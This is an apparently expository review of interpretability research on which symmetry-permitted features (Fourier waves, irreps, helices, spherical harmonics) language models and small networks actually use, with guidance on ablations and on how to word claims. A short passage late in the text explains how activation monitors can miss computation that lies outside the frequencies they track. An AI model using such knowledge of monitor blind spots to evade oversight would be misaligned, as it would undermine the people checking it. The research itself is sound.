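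The match for degree 1 is much less surprising because the books were chosen for having statistics that already follow the sky. The match for degree 2 is only slightly above 0.35, the value that 5% of the shuffles exceed. The researchers' simulations suggest that 32 to 64 times as much text of this kind would give a sphere as clear as the one in Mistral Large 2. The researchers consider it plausible that the model was trained on that much, but they did not examine its training data.

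### Structure that the symmetry does not predict

Even in Qwen3-235B, the angle between objects leaves 42% of the variation unexplained. Some of the rest has a clear meaning. In Mistral Large 2, the largest component mainly separates stars from constellations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that when a prompt contained the word "star" or "constellation", the activations fell on that word's side, whatever the object was.

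The rotation argument does not predict this component, because it represents each object only by its position, and no rotation turns a star into a constellation. One could extend the argument by giving stars and constellations separate spheres. It would then permit a feature that distinguishes the two types and does not change under rotation. But a researcher would have to know that the type matters before making this change.

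Gemma's representation of US states has a similar component, its largest, which responds to whether the model splits a state's name into two pieces, as it does with "New York" and "West Virginia". Karkada and colleagues left this component out of their comparison with the map. In both models, the spatial symmetry did not predict the largest component, so a search restricted to the permitted list would have missed it.

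Other departures from symmetry distort the waves it allows. The curve of historical years has kinks at the two world wars because Wikipedia has so many articles about those years. In Gemma, years that share their last digits, such as 1735 and 1835, have similar activations because the model processes years digit by digit.

Karkada and colleagues show why the circles can persist when words also have unrelated features. They consider an idealised vocabulary in which each word has a season and several yes/no properties, such as singular or plural, and the season and each property influence co-occurrence independently. The eigenvectors then separate into seasonal waves and directions for the other properties, so the embedding still contains all the permitted waves alongside those other directions.

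### What the shapes leave open

None of these studies shows that a language model uses the higher waves or harmonics, because none removed them from a model and measured the effect on its output. Showing this would require interventions like those other researchers have made on calendar and number features. *On the Dissociation of Order and Identity in Number Manifold Representations* (Hindupur, Fel and Ba, 2026) makes the general point that explaining why a representation has a certain shape does not establish how a network computes with it.

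Waves among the principal components are weak evidence even that the data oscillate. *From Neurons to Neutrons* (2024) describes work by Shinn on "phantom oscillations", the waves of several frequencies that principal component analysis produces from smooth data that do not oscillate. The slowest wave explains the most variance, and Karkada and colleagues predict the same ordering. A higher-frequency wave may therefore reflect only that neighbouring months or years have similar vectors.

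Higher-frequency waves make it easier to read a position from an embedding. Karkada and colleagues prove that, for a long sequence whose slowest waves are the largest, the squared error of the best linear probe falls at least about as fast as one over the number of components it can use. The error in reading years from Wikipedia embeddings fell at about this rate.

The results for the sky are a specific reason to doubt that models read positions this way. When asked directly and allowed to reason first, the models could state the coordinates of most objects to within 1°, far more precisely than the sphere allows. Even gpt-oss-120b, in which the sphere is barely present, located over 70% of the objects to within 1°. Berdnikov and Liokumovich leave open what role the sphere plays in the models.

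The theorems also cover only trained word embeddings, and Storan and colleagues note that applying them to a transformer's activations depends on an empirical premise. They chose months, chords and stars because the statistics of these words have a clear symmetry, which many families of words lack. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) adds that accounts based on co-occurrence describe a static shape, whereas a language model transforms its representations from layer to layer. It reports that the average pattern of attention correlates strongly with co-occurrence, which may help explain why the predictions work as well as they do in language models.

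Language models differ most clearly from word embeddings in their use of context. A word embedding gives "May" a single vector, so the verb "may" distorts the month's position. In Gemma, "May" on its own stays out of place on the circle of months through all the layers, but after the words "The month of the year is", it moves towards its place from layer to layer. The sphere that represents objects in the sky depends on context even more. When Berdnikov and Liokumovich replaced their questions about nearby objects with general ones, such as who discovered an object or how hot it is, the sphere almost vanished from the eight largest components.

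## Tests of which number and calendar features language models compute with

The word statistics that Karkada and colleagues studied can explain why a language model represents the months in a circle, but not whether it uses the circle to compute. Other researchers have tested this by altering calendar and number features inside models.

In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024), Engels, Michaud and colleagues found circular representations of weekdays or months in GPT-2, Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B. They also gave these models calendar sums, such as "Four months from January is", and took the highest-scoring weekday or month as the model's answer.

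| Model | Weekday sums correct, out of 49 | Month sums correct, out of 144 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 8 | 10 |
| Mistral 7B | 31 | 125 |
| Llama 3 8B | 29 | 143 |
| Random guessing | 7 | 12 |

GPT-2 has both circles but does no better than guessing, and nothing in these results shows that it uses them. It may still use them for something else, such as predicting seasonal words.

### Moving a day around the circle

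For the two models that could do the sums, Engels and colleagues altered the circle directly. Given a prompt about Monday, they replaced the activation at the word "Monday" in three steps:

1. They found the plane in which the weekdays lie on a circle.
2. Within that plane, they moved the activation to the point for another day, such as Friday.
3. They set everything outside the plane to its average over all the prompts, so that no other trace of Monday remained.

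In the early layers, this intervention changed the scores of the answers almost as much as replacing the whole activation with one from a real Friday prompt. In a test on Mistral 7B that also used points inside and outside the circle, the answer depended on the point's angle.

The circle in this test is the wave of frequency 1, so that frequency is nearly enough for the later layers to identify the day in the prompt, although it has only two of the six nontrivial dimensions that the weekly cycle permits. The test doesn't show that the models ignore frequencies 2 and 3, because the researchers did not try removing those frequencies alone. It also doesn't show how the models add two days to Monday, because the effect fades around layers 15 to 17, where the models copy the day to the end of the prompt, and the addition happens after that.

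Engels and colleagues also suggested that the circle represents time continuously. In Mistral 7B, "very early on Monday" lay slightly towards Sunday and "very late on Monday" slightly towards Tuesday. *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) found the same kind of shift in Llama 3.1 8B, but phrases such as "very rainy" caused shifts of similar size.

They then gave the model prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation up to halfway towards a neighbouring day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours, or about a minute. Moving the activation the same distance along a direction that separates early from late, outside the circle's plane, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

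Gupta and colleagues conclude that the circle consists of seven separate positions, because moving the activation around it in an early layer had little effect near each day and a large effect between days. This affects which features are permitted, since a seven-day cycle permits three frequencies and a continuous cycle permits infinitely many.

### Why decimal writing favours 2, 5, 10 and 100

Adding 1 to either input of a sum adds 1 to the answer. Because ordinary numbers do not wrap around as weekdays do, waves of any period fit this symmetry, including periods of 7 or 23.6, so the symmetry gives no reason to expect any particular period.

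The way we write numbers favors certain periods. The last digit repeats every ten numbers, so any feature that depends only on the last digit is a constant plus a sum of waves with periods of 10, 5, 3⅓, 2.5 and 2. A feature that depends on the last two digits can also contain waves with periods such as 100, 50 and 20.

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10 in the number embeddings of every pretrained model they examined, including Llama 4, GPT-OSS, DeepSeek-V3 and older word embeddings. The same peaks appear in counts of how often each number occurs in the training text, presumably because writers favour round numbers.

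To test the effect of the number system, Fu and colleagues trained models on six-digit addition in base 10, base 15 and base 16, and used linear probes to read each number's remainder after division. In base 10, the probes recovered the remainders perfectly for division by 2, 5 and 10, and in base 15 for division by 3, 5 and 15. In base 16, the peaks fell at irregular periods and the probes did no better than chance. They explain that a sum modulo 10 splits into separate problems modulo 2 and modulo 5, and a sum modulo 15 into problems modulo 3 and modulo 5, but a sum modulo 16 does not split this way.

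### A periodic signal that cannot give the remainder

A peak at period 10 does not guarantee that a model can read the last digit. Suppose a model stored each number from 0 to 999 as a single value, the number plus its last digit, so that 47 was stored as 54 and 50 as 50. The wave of period 10 would be about twice as tall as waves with nearly the same period. But the numbers ending in 7 would have values from 14 to 1,004, mixed in with the values of numbers with other endings, so a linear probe could identify the last digit hardly better than chance.

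Fu and colleagues prove that a linear probe can read a remainder from number embeddings only if they contain some signal at the right period, but that even an arbitrarily strong signal may not be enough. The signal measures how far apart the average embeddings for the different remainders are. For the probe to work, the embeddings of numbers with the same remainder must also be close together relative to the distance between those averages.

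They found this failure in a trained network. They trained several types of language model, each with about 300 million parameters, on the same 10 billion tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads). On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, probes for the last digit scored 85 on a transformer but stayed at chance on an LSTM, an older type of network, even though the LSTM had a stronger signal at period 10.

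Replacing every number in the training text with a random one, while keeping each number's overall frequency, left the transformer's peaks in place but reduced the probes to chance. Swapping the numbers in one passage for those in another lowered the probes' score from 85 to 29. The peaks therefore require only the frequencies, but much of what makes remainders readable to a probe comes from the words around the numbers.

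Being able to read a remainder from a model shows only that the feature is present, not that the model computes with it. The model trained on the original text later learned to add six- and nine-digit numbers faster than the one trained on random numbers, which suggests that the better embeddings help. But the two models may differ in other ways, and Fu and colleagues did not remove the waves to test their effect. For the newer models, they report peaks and probe results. The interventions described here used models released between 2019 and 2024.

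### Removing waves from GPT-2 XL

In *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-2 XL to add numbers up to 260, and it got 99.7% of unseen sums right. They measured how each layer's output changed the scores of all the possible answers and split these changes into waves. They found long waves, as well as peaks at periods of around 10, 5, 2.5 and 2, and tested the model with waves removed.

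For 15 + 93, the long waves favour answers near 108, and the short waves favour answers that leave the same remainder as 108 when divided by some number. The wave of period 2, for example, favours even numbers. The long waves alone are too imprecise to separate 108 from its neighbours, but the long and short waves together single it out.

A transformer alternates between attention layers and layers of neurons. The table gives the accuracy after the researchers removed either the long waves or the short ones (periods up to about 10) from the outputs of these layers.

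| Layers filtered | Accuracy without long waves | Accuracy without short waves |
|---|---|---|
| Attention | 99.1% | 78.4% |
| Neurons | 35.9% | 98.1% |
| Both | 5.9% | 27.1% |

The errors also fit this division of labour. Without long waves in the neuron layers, the model usually got the last digit right but missed by amounts such as 10, 50 or 100. Without short waves in the attention layers, it missed by less than 6. However, each filter removed a whole range of periods at once, so the test shows that GPT-2 XL needs short waves, but not that it needs exactly the four periods with peaks.

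Pretrained number embeddings also helped a smaller model learn to add. When Zhou and colleagues trained GPT-2 small on addition from random starting weights, it reached only 54% accuracy. With the pretrained embeddings held fixed and all other weights starting random, it reached 100% on all five seeds. These embeddings contain more than waves, so the comparison doesn't isolate the waves' contribution.

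The evidence for other models is weaker. In GPT-J and Phi-2, which had no extra training on addition, the researchers found similar peaks but did not remove them. For GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and PaLM-2, they had only the models' answers. All the errors of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and 87% of PaLM-2's, were multiples of 10. Such errors are weak evidence that a model uses waves, because adding digit by digit and forgetting to carry a 1 also produces them.

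### The number helix

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, tested specific periods in GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B without training them further. They modelled the activation for a number *a* as a combination of *a* itself and the cosine and sine waves of periods 2, 5, 10 and 100. Only eight of these nine quantities vary, because the sine wave of period 2 is zero at every whole number. A straight line combined with a circle makes a helix, so they call the shape a generalised helix.

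To test the helix, they gave the model a sum with the wrong first number and replaced the activation at that number with the helix's approximation of the activation for the right number. They measured how much this raised the score of the right answer. In GPT-J, at the best layer, the real activation raised the score by 8.34 and the helix by 7.21, or 86% as much. The first nine principal components achieved 73% of the real activation's increase, and a nine-term polynomial achieved 37%. A helix fitted to the numbers in random order did not work, so flexibility alone doesn't explain the helix's success.

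Removing the helix from the activations did about as much damage as removing the activations entirely. For the inputs to addition in GPT-J, we therefore have evidence that the helix is both necessary and nearly sufficient.

The helix works less well for some other tasks. The table gives the share of the real activation's effect that each approximation recovered in GPT-J.

| Task | Helix | First nine principal components |
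|---|---|---|
| a + b | 86% | 73% |
| a − 23 | 95% | 83% |
| a ÷ 5, rounded down | 83% | 96% |
| a × 1.5 | 66% | 85% |
| Solve x − a = 0 | 68% | 71% |

On the last three tasks, the principal components recovered more than the helix did, so GPT-J's number representations must contain useful structure that the helix leaves out.

The list of periods was also partly the researchers' choice. They included 100 both because the wave with that period was large and because our number system is decimal. The peak at period 2 appeared when they analysed 360 numbers but not 361, though later tests supported including it.

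The main unanswered question is how the model adds. In GPT-J, layers 14 to 18 turn the helices for *a* and *b* into a helix for *a* + *b*, which later layers convert into an answer. Kantamneni and Tegmark suspect that the neurons multiply waves, using identities such as cos(a + b) = cos a cos b − sin a sin b, but they could not isolate this step. The helix for the sum had a weaker effect in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other two models, and they think Llama 3.1 8B probably adds somewhat differently.

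### Narrow rules or waves?

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) reached a different conclusion by examining individual neurons in Llama 3 8B and 70B, Pythia-6.9B and GPT-J. About 200 neurons per layer, or 1.5%, were enough to reproduce most of Llama 3 8B's arithmetic. Many of these neurons follow a simple rule. For example, one is active when the answer to a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of the numbers in that range.

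An automatic procedure matched 91% of the most important neurons in Llama 3 8B to such rules. The researchers then removed the neurons for each rule and compared the model's accuracy on sums the rule covers with its accuracy on other sums. They conclude that the models add with a "bag of heuristics" and that waves are only part of a more complex mechanism.

In 2025, Anthropic traced the features that Claude 3.5 Haiku uses and linked them into circuits. The addition circuit contains features that work like entries in a lookup table. In a review of *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, the blogger ht0324 gives the example of a feature that is active when one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, and that favours answers ending in 5.

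These accounts conflict less than they seem to, because a rule about last digits is also a sum of waves. A feature that detects numbers ending in 6 is active at 6, 16, 26 and so on, and this pattern is a constant plus waves of all five periods from the ten-hour clock. A rule about a range, such as 150 to 180, consists mostly of long waves. We therefore cannot tell from finding waves whether a model multiplies cosines or looks up digits, just as we could not tell from finding an irrep whether the group networks multiplied matrices or detected cosets.

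Researchers still disagree about whether the rules form a single algorithm, and neither side's evidence settles it. Kantamneni and Tegmark did not find the step that combines the waves. Nikankin and colleagues counted a neuron as following a rule if the prompts that activated it most overlapped with the rule's prompts by more than 60%, so some neurons may follow their rules only roughly.

### Adding months as decimal numbers

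The calendar sums also leave open how a model combines its inputs. To add six months to August, it could rotate August by six months around the circle, or it could treat August as 8, add 6 to get 14, and convert 14 to February. The first method resembles how small transformers trained on modular addition use waves that fit the modulus. *Assign and Add* (Exoo, Bietti and Sous, 2026) reports such waves for addition modulo 59.

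In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 3.1 8B takes the second route. It combines the month and the number of months in the neurons of layer 18, at the last position in the prompt. The circle for the answer is not reliably detectable at that position until layers 22 to 25. To find out what layer 18 computes, the researchers moved activations between calendar questions and ordinary sums.

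Transferring the part that represents the sum from "6 + 8 =" into a question about months tended to make the model answer February. Transferring it from "six months after August" into an ordinary addition problem made the model answer 14 or 114. Transfers from month questions produced the predicted number, or that number plus 100, in over 60% of cases, and never produced a month.

Transfers from questions with sums of 9 and 21 also led to different numbers, although both sums mean September. The two sums are exactly one cycle apart, so no wave that the 12-month cycle permits can separate them. The model must therefore use features that the cycle does not permit. Probes trained on ordinary addition found waves with periods of 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100, of which the 12-month cycle permits only period 2.

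Feucht and colleagues used these probes to alter the sum inside calendar questions, and the answers changed to the expected month, weekday or hour. But they had to make the waves ten times their normal size, which suggests that the waves alone may not fully control the answer.

Twenty-eight neurons in layer 18, about 0.2% of the layer, do most of the adding. Removing them cut accuracy on ordinary sums from 95% to 24%, while removing all the other neurons in the layer cut it only to 86%. The 28 neurons form separate groups, one for each period. Removing just the two neurons for period 2 shifted probability from the correct month towards neighbouring months with the wrong parity.

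In this model, a neuron that follows a narrow rule can also belong to a group whose combined computation is described by a wave. For questions about hours, one of these neurons combines a signal for starting hours that are multiples of five with a signal for additions of 1, 6, 11 and so on. This looks like one of the heuristics that Nikankin and colleagues describe. But each neuron for period 5 also contributes a vector in the same plane, and together the vectors point to the sum's position on a circle of period 5.

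The results of Feucht and colleagues are compatible with those of Engels and colleagues, who altered the circle at the word for the day or month, before the addition. The circle can represent the input there even if the model later adds with decimal waves. However, the two studies used different versions of Llama, and Feucht and colleagues tested only forward additions such as "six months after August". They did not work out how the model converts the sum in that example, 14, to February.

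Many errors seem to arise in that conversion. With additions of up to 12 months, Llama 3.1 8B got 82% of the month questions right, and most of its errors were on questions that ran past the end of the year. The researchers also took month questions that the model answered wrongly, including longer ones such as "twenty months after October", and transferred their activations into ordinary sums. The correct total, which is 30 for the October question, appeared in 63% of cases.

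## Errors from confusing allowed with used features, and how to word claims

Llama 3.1 8B represents the months in a circle, but it adds months using waves whose frequencies the 12-month cycle does not allow. A researcher who derived the six frequencies the cycle allows, found some of them in the model and stopped there would have described its arithmetic incorrectly. Seven errors of this kind are easy to make because each starts from a true fact about the network.

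### Seven mistaken inferences

The simplest error is to report the features a symmetry allows as the features the network uses. The sentence "the network adds with Fourier waves" is true whether a network uses five frequencies or all 56, and even if its weights are random. Nanda and colleagues could remove 51 of the 56 frequencies from their transformer's scores without harm, so listing all 56 as that network's features would have been wrong about 91% of them.

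We can't generalise from one seed to the architecture, because the random starting weights affect which features a network learns. Of the four S5 transformers that Chughtai and colleagues trained, two used the standard irrep and two used standard times sign. More seeds help, but slowly. If a feature appears in all of n independent runs, we can be 95% confident only that it appears in at least 0.05^(1/n) of all such runs, which is 5% for one run, 47% for four and 94% for fifty. The same reasoning applies to absent features, so the six-dimensional irrep, which appeared in none of 50 runs on S5, could still appear in up to 6% of runs.

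Another error is to conclude that a network uses a feature because the feature accounts for much of the variance in its activations. Let h be an activation vector and W the weight matrix that the next layer applies to it. If Wv = 0 for some direction v, then W(h + cv) = Wh for any number c. A feature in such a direction can account for most of the variance without affecting the output. In the main S5 network, 77% of the variance in the standard-irrep neurons came from parts that the researchers could remove without changing the loss.

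We cannot infer a network's mechanism from which irreps are present. Each irrep corresponds to a block of functions, and different computations can use the same block. S5 has 156 subgroups but only seven irreps, so even if we knew that a network detects cosets, we generally could not identify the subgroup from the irrep. Chughtai et al. and Stander et al. both found weights concentrated on irreps in networks of the same design, but they described different algorithms.

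A researcher can also stop searching at the first block that fits. The blocks are at right angles to one another, so a good fit to one gives no information about the rest. Activations for the night sky can fit a sphere equally well whether or not they contain harmonics of degree 2, and the first description of them left those harmonics out. To catch this error, a researcher has to subtract the fitted block and examine what remains.

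Relying on the bound when the symmetry is only approximate can go wrong in two ways. The network may have features that the symmetry argument doesn't cover, such as the component that separates stars from constellations in Mistral Large 2. An irregularity can also look like a permitted feature. If one month is irregular, as "may" is, a deviation confined to that month has a sixth of its squared size in each of frequencies 1 to 5 and a twelfth each in frequency 6 and the constant. A faint trace of frequency 4 may therefore come from one unusual word rather than from the yearly cycle.

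The last error is to trim the list of allowed features after seeing the data and then call the match a prediction. The symmetry of the chords permits eight nontrivial irreps, which can form 255 different shortlists, so one of them will match whatever the data contain. Storan and colleagues left out the one-dimensional irreps after seeing the data, so their comparison tests the shape of the remaining circles but not the choice of irreps. Selecting data to suit the list has much the same effect, as when they kept four astronomy books from a set of 24. Fixing the list beforehand avoids the problem, as does testing on data held back from the analysis, such as their unseen chorales.

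### What the confusion costs in practice

Levine treats selection as a safety problem because two networks with equally low training loss can behave differently on unfamiliar inputs. A good fit alone is weak evidence that a network has learned a sensible algorithm. Levine notes that large networks can reach zero training error even on labels that are pure noise, and that a two-layer network with 2n + d parameters can fit any labelling of n points in d dimensions.

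On the 113-hour clock, two networks can use different frequencies and have exactly equal losses. Suppose one adds using only frequency 14 and the other using only frequency 35, with waves of the same height. For every sum, both produce the same 113 scores but assign them to different answers. In the frequency-14 network, the highest-scoring wrong answers are 8 hours from the correct one, because 14 × 8 = 112 is one less than 113. In the frequency-35 network, they are 42 hours away, because 35 × 42 = 1,470 is one more than 13 × 113. If a slightly corrupted input disturbs the scores, the first network will tend to miss by 8 hours and the second by 42.

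Levine's argument is about prediction, but it also applies to tools that work on a network's internals. A monitor, for example, is a program that checks activations for signs of trouble. One tuned to frequency 14 would detect nothing useful in the frequency-35 network.

Monitoring the whole permitted set would avoid this problem but would be less sensitive. In the transformer of Nanda and colleagues, only 10 of the 112 nontrivial dimensions matter to the answer. Suppose all 112 carry equal random noise and a monitor adds up the squared changes in them. The squared size of a change in the ten used dimensions must then be about √(112/10) ≈ 3.3 times as large to stand out as clearly as it would if the monitor tracked only those ten. The monitor would also raise alarms about changes that cannot affect the answer. Even a monitor that covers the whole permitted set could miss the computation if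 the model computes outside that set, as Llama 3.1 8B does when it adds months.

Edits can fail in similar ways. Deleting a five-dimensional irrep from the main S5 network would change almost nothing, and deleting the sign irrep would still leave the network about 99.9% confident in its correct answers. Deleting every permitted irrep would have an effect, but in a larger model it could also destroy information that other tasks need. These examples come from small networks, and it is unknown how often such mismatches would cause a monitor or an edit to fail in a deployed model.

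### A form for claims in six parts

Most of the seven errors are possible only because a claim leaves something out. A complete claim gives:

1. the symmetry, and how well it holds;
2. the number of permitted features, in irreps and dimensions where both exist;
3. the chance level, or the result of a random control;
4. the features present, with the threshold for counting them and the number of seeds;
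5. the features used, with the intervention that tested them;
6. whatever lies outside the permitted set.

If nobody has measured one of these parts, the writer should say so. A missing fifth part is probably the most useful to report, because it means the feature has been found but not shown to matter.

The sixth part needs some care because waves of all frequencies can together describe any pattern over the twelve months, so a feature that depends only on the month can never lie outside the list. A feature can lie outside the list if it depends on something else, such as how a model splits a word into pieces. A forbidden combination, such as a wave of frequency 28 in an input with a wave of frequency 14 in the answer, can also lie outside it.

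For group tasks, a typical short claim is "the network multiplies permutations using the irreps of S5". For the main network of Chughtai and colleagues, the full version would be:

Multiplication in S5 is exactly symmetric, although the network saw only 40% of the table in training. The symmetry permits six nontrivial irreps with 119 dimensions in total. In this network, the standard irrep holds 93% of the embedding's variance, compared with 13.3% expected by chance, and the sign irrep holds 7%, compared with 0.8%. No other irrep exceeds its chance level. Removing the standard irrep from the scores raises the loss from 0.0000024 to 7.23, and removing the sign irrep raises it to 0.0006, so this network uses both. The traces of the two irreps leave about 15% of the variance in the scores unexplained, and it is unknown how much of this breaks the symmetry. Over 50 seeds, networks most often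 ended with two irreps, but not always these two.

The last sentence is worded cautiously because scores can respect the symmetry without being sums of traces. The circuits Wu and colleagues describe are equivariant in each input separately, though the architecture does not require this, and their scores are not proportional to traces. Some or all of the 15% may therefore be allowed by the symmetry.

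For equivariant networks, consider the claim "NequIP uses directional features up to degree 3". The pruning experiment of Wang, Gu and colleagues supports a narrower one:

The design makes the network equivariant under rotations, apart from rounding errors, and so rules out any feature that breaks this symmetry. With a maximum degree of 3, it allows 174 paths. In one model trained on low-symmetry crystals, removing the 104 lowest-ranked paths together raised the force error by 1.8%, while removing 104 random paths from the same layers raised it by 125%. The other 70 paths are therefore enough to keep the error within 2% of its original value, though some of them may be unnecessary. The experiment ranked paths by their effect on the error and set no threshold for counting a feature as present, so there is no separate list of present features to report.

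This version also makes it harder to apply the result to other materials, such as aspirin, where removing the same share of paths did far more damage.

The language-model claim is "Mistral Large 2 represents the night sky as a sphere". With the measurements of Storan and colleagues, it becomes:

The angle between two objects explains 49% of the variation in how similar their activations are, so rotation symmetry holds only roughly. The symmetry permits infinitely many degrees of spherical harmonics, but the released data have only 16 components per layer, enough for the first three degrees. At layer 72, the activations match degree 1 with a cosine similarity of 0.92 and degree 2 with 0.73. When the objects were shuffled, 95% of the values were below 0.17 for degree 1 and 0.21 for degree 2. These figures come from one training run of one model, though five of seven models have harmonics in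 clear order of degree. Nobody has removed a harmonic and measured the effect, so it is unknown which harmonics the model uses. The largest component mainly separates stars from constellations and is not among the features the symmetry permits.

Storan and colleagues chose layer 72 because a linear map recovers the objects' positions best there, so a typical layer may match less closely.

### Why a loose bound is still useful

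The list of permitted features is worth deriving even though a network can ignore 51 of the 56, because the bound can also strictly limit how features combine. On the 113-hour clock, exact symmetry leaves only one in 12,769 of a network's scores free to vary independently. If designers build the symmetry into the network, the bound also rules out some features whatever the weights are. For example, an equivariant network on a 12-hour clock that receives only frequency 2 cannot produce frequency 1, so a researcher need not look for it.

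The derived list also gives researchers a basis for measurement. The transformer of Nanda and colleagues stores each hour as 128 numbers, and no single number corresponds to a frequency. Without the waves, a researcher would not know which directions to remove. The blocks' shares of the variance add up to 100%, so we can tell exactly how much variance a proposed set leaves out.

Symmetry can also reduce the time needed to check an explanation. For m neurons and a group with n elements, the time to test every input grows as mn³, while the time to run Wu and colleagues' program grows as mn². For S5, the measured saving was only about threefold, but it should be greater for larger groups.

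The bound also helps in planning experiments, because it describes the family of features that training can produce. Suppose that each run on the 113-hour clock ends with five of the 56 frequencies, all equally likely. After n runs, the expected number of frequencies that have never appeared is 56 × (51/56)ⁿ, which falls to one after about 43 runs. A study with five seeds can show that the choice varies, but it will miss most of the possible frequencies.

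### Backup components

Another objection is that ablation, on which the fifth part of the form depends, can mislead, partly because other components may make up for the loss. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes this in the language model Chinchilla 7B, where removing one attention layer led another to have a larger effect. The model was trained without dropout, which researchers had suspected of causing such compensation. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which could teach the rest to compensate.

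Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Co-Ablation*, examine a well-known case in GPT-2 small. The model reads a sentence about Mary and John in which John gives a drink to somebody, and has to supply the name "Mary". Three attention heads (the separate units within attention layers) contribute heavily to writing that name. The right name's lead over the wrong one is originally 2.57, and removing all three heads changes it by only 0.28 because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the total from removing each one alone.

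Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact network. Their method therefore removes the main components first, then measures how much the effect of removing each remaining component has grown. They scored the method by the probability that it ranks a known backup above another head, which is 0.5 for random guessing. It scored 0.94, compared with 0.67 for the best method that used only the intact network. When they instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the score fell to 0.40, so the result depends on which heads are removed first.

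The same procedure applies to irreps. In the seven-hour clock example, it would show that accuracy depends on frequency 2 once frequency 1 is removed.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, dispute the idea that backups switch on at all. They studied four language models that judge statements true or false, and in each they found one or two neurons that carry about half of the verdict. They then varied the signal in these neurons on a scale λ. At λ = 1 the signal is normal, at −1 it is the signal from the opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. The contribution E of a later component to the verdict was close to a straight line,

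E(λ) = own + γλ,

where "own" is the part that does not depend on the key neurons. If γ is negative, the component already works against the key neurons' signal in the intact model. Weakening the signal then weakens the opposition, which looks from outside like a repair.

Of the 81 later components that Ahmad and colleagues tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. These proportions may not hold for models in general, because the team chose components whose weights promote or suppress words about truth. The straight-line fit also fails beyond λ = −1, where the response levels off. Still, lines fitted at three values of λ predicted much of the variation at held-out values.

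The two accounts are partly compatible, since a perfectly dormant backup is an idealised case. On the GPT-2 task about names, seven of the ten heads that Ahmad and colleagues could test followed the straight-line rule, and all seven opposed the signal. In their account, setting a component to zero or to its average puts it at an arbitrary point on the scale λ, and the point differs from prompt to prompt. Two standard ablations of the same component can therefore give different results, so a claim of use should state which one the researcher applied.

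### Activations that no real input produces

Ablation can also put a network into a state it never reaches by itself. If the months lie on a circle, setting frequency 1 to zero moves all of them to the centre, where no month normally lies. Later layers may respond to that point in a way that has little to do with how they normally function.

Using natural values does not always solve the problem. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) shows this with a disc of radius r. Combining the horizontal coordinate of (r, 0) with the vertical coordinate of (0, r) gives (r, r), which is 41% further from the centre than the two original points, both on the disc's edge. The paper also tests three common kinds of intervention on real networks. In each case, the altered activations differed from natural ones by more than samples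 of natural activations differed from one another.

Grant and colleagues do not conclude that such interventions are invalid. A shift is harmless to a claim about the output if later layers ignore its direction. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that ordinary inputs leave inactive, because the output may then match the researcher's prediction for the wrong reason. Moving Monday's activation to Friday's place on the circle of weekdays therefore seems safer than deleting the circle. Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge their waves tenfold, so by the same reasoning their result is weaker evidence than an intervention at normal size would have been.

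### More than one explanation can pass

Testing whether a network follows a proposed algorithm requires matching the network's activations to the algorithm's steps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that if any invertible function may be used for this matching, every network that solves a task can be matched with every algorithm that solves it. The proof also assumes, among other conditions, that each layer preserves all information about the input.

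The theorem guarantees only that a translation exists, and such a translation might fail on new inputs. But Sutter and colleagues trained complex translations that passed the intervention test perfectly on held-out sentences, even for language models with random weights. When they allowed only linear translations, they found a nearly perfect match only in a fully trained model.

A researcher cannot adjust features derived from a symmetry to make an explanation fit, because the split into irreps is linear and the group fixes it before anyone looks at the network. Researchers who fit a circle or a helix to a language model's activations have more freedom, so they need controls, such as repeating the fit with shuffled labels.

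Many explanations can pass the same test, even when the test is fixed and strict. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a network to compute XOR, which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, small enough for them to test every possible circuit, meaning every part of the network that connects inputs to the output. They found 85 circuits that computed XOR perfectly by themselves. Each had an average of 535.8 consistent interpretations as a set of logic gates.

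Larger networks had more explanations. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, but more than one remained, and choosing the simplest circuit did not leave a single explanation either. These results concern small networks, but they show why sufficiency is weak evidence of use. If 85 circuits can each perform the task alone, showing that one of them can does not establish that the network depends on it. To test for dependence, a researcher also has to remove that circuit from the full network.

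Whether the lack of a unique explanation matters depends on what the explanation is for. Méloux and colleagues point out that several explanations could be acceptable if they predict the network's behaviour or allow people to control it. A claim about used features may even hold under rival explanations. For example, the main S5 network fails without its standard irrep whether it multiplies matrices or detects cosets.

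A claim about the mechanism needs more evidence. Wu and colleagues regard interventions and accuracy proofs as complementary because interventions are better at refuting an explanation and proofs at supporting one.
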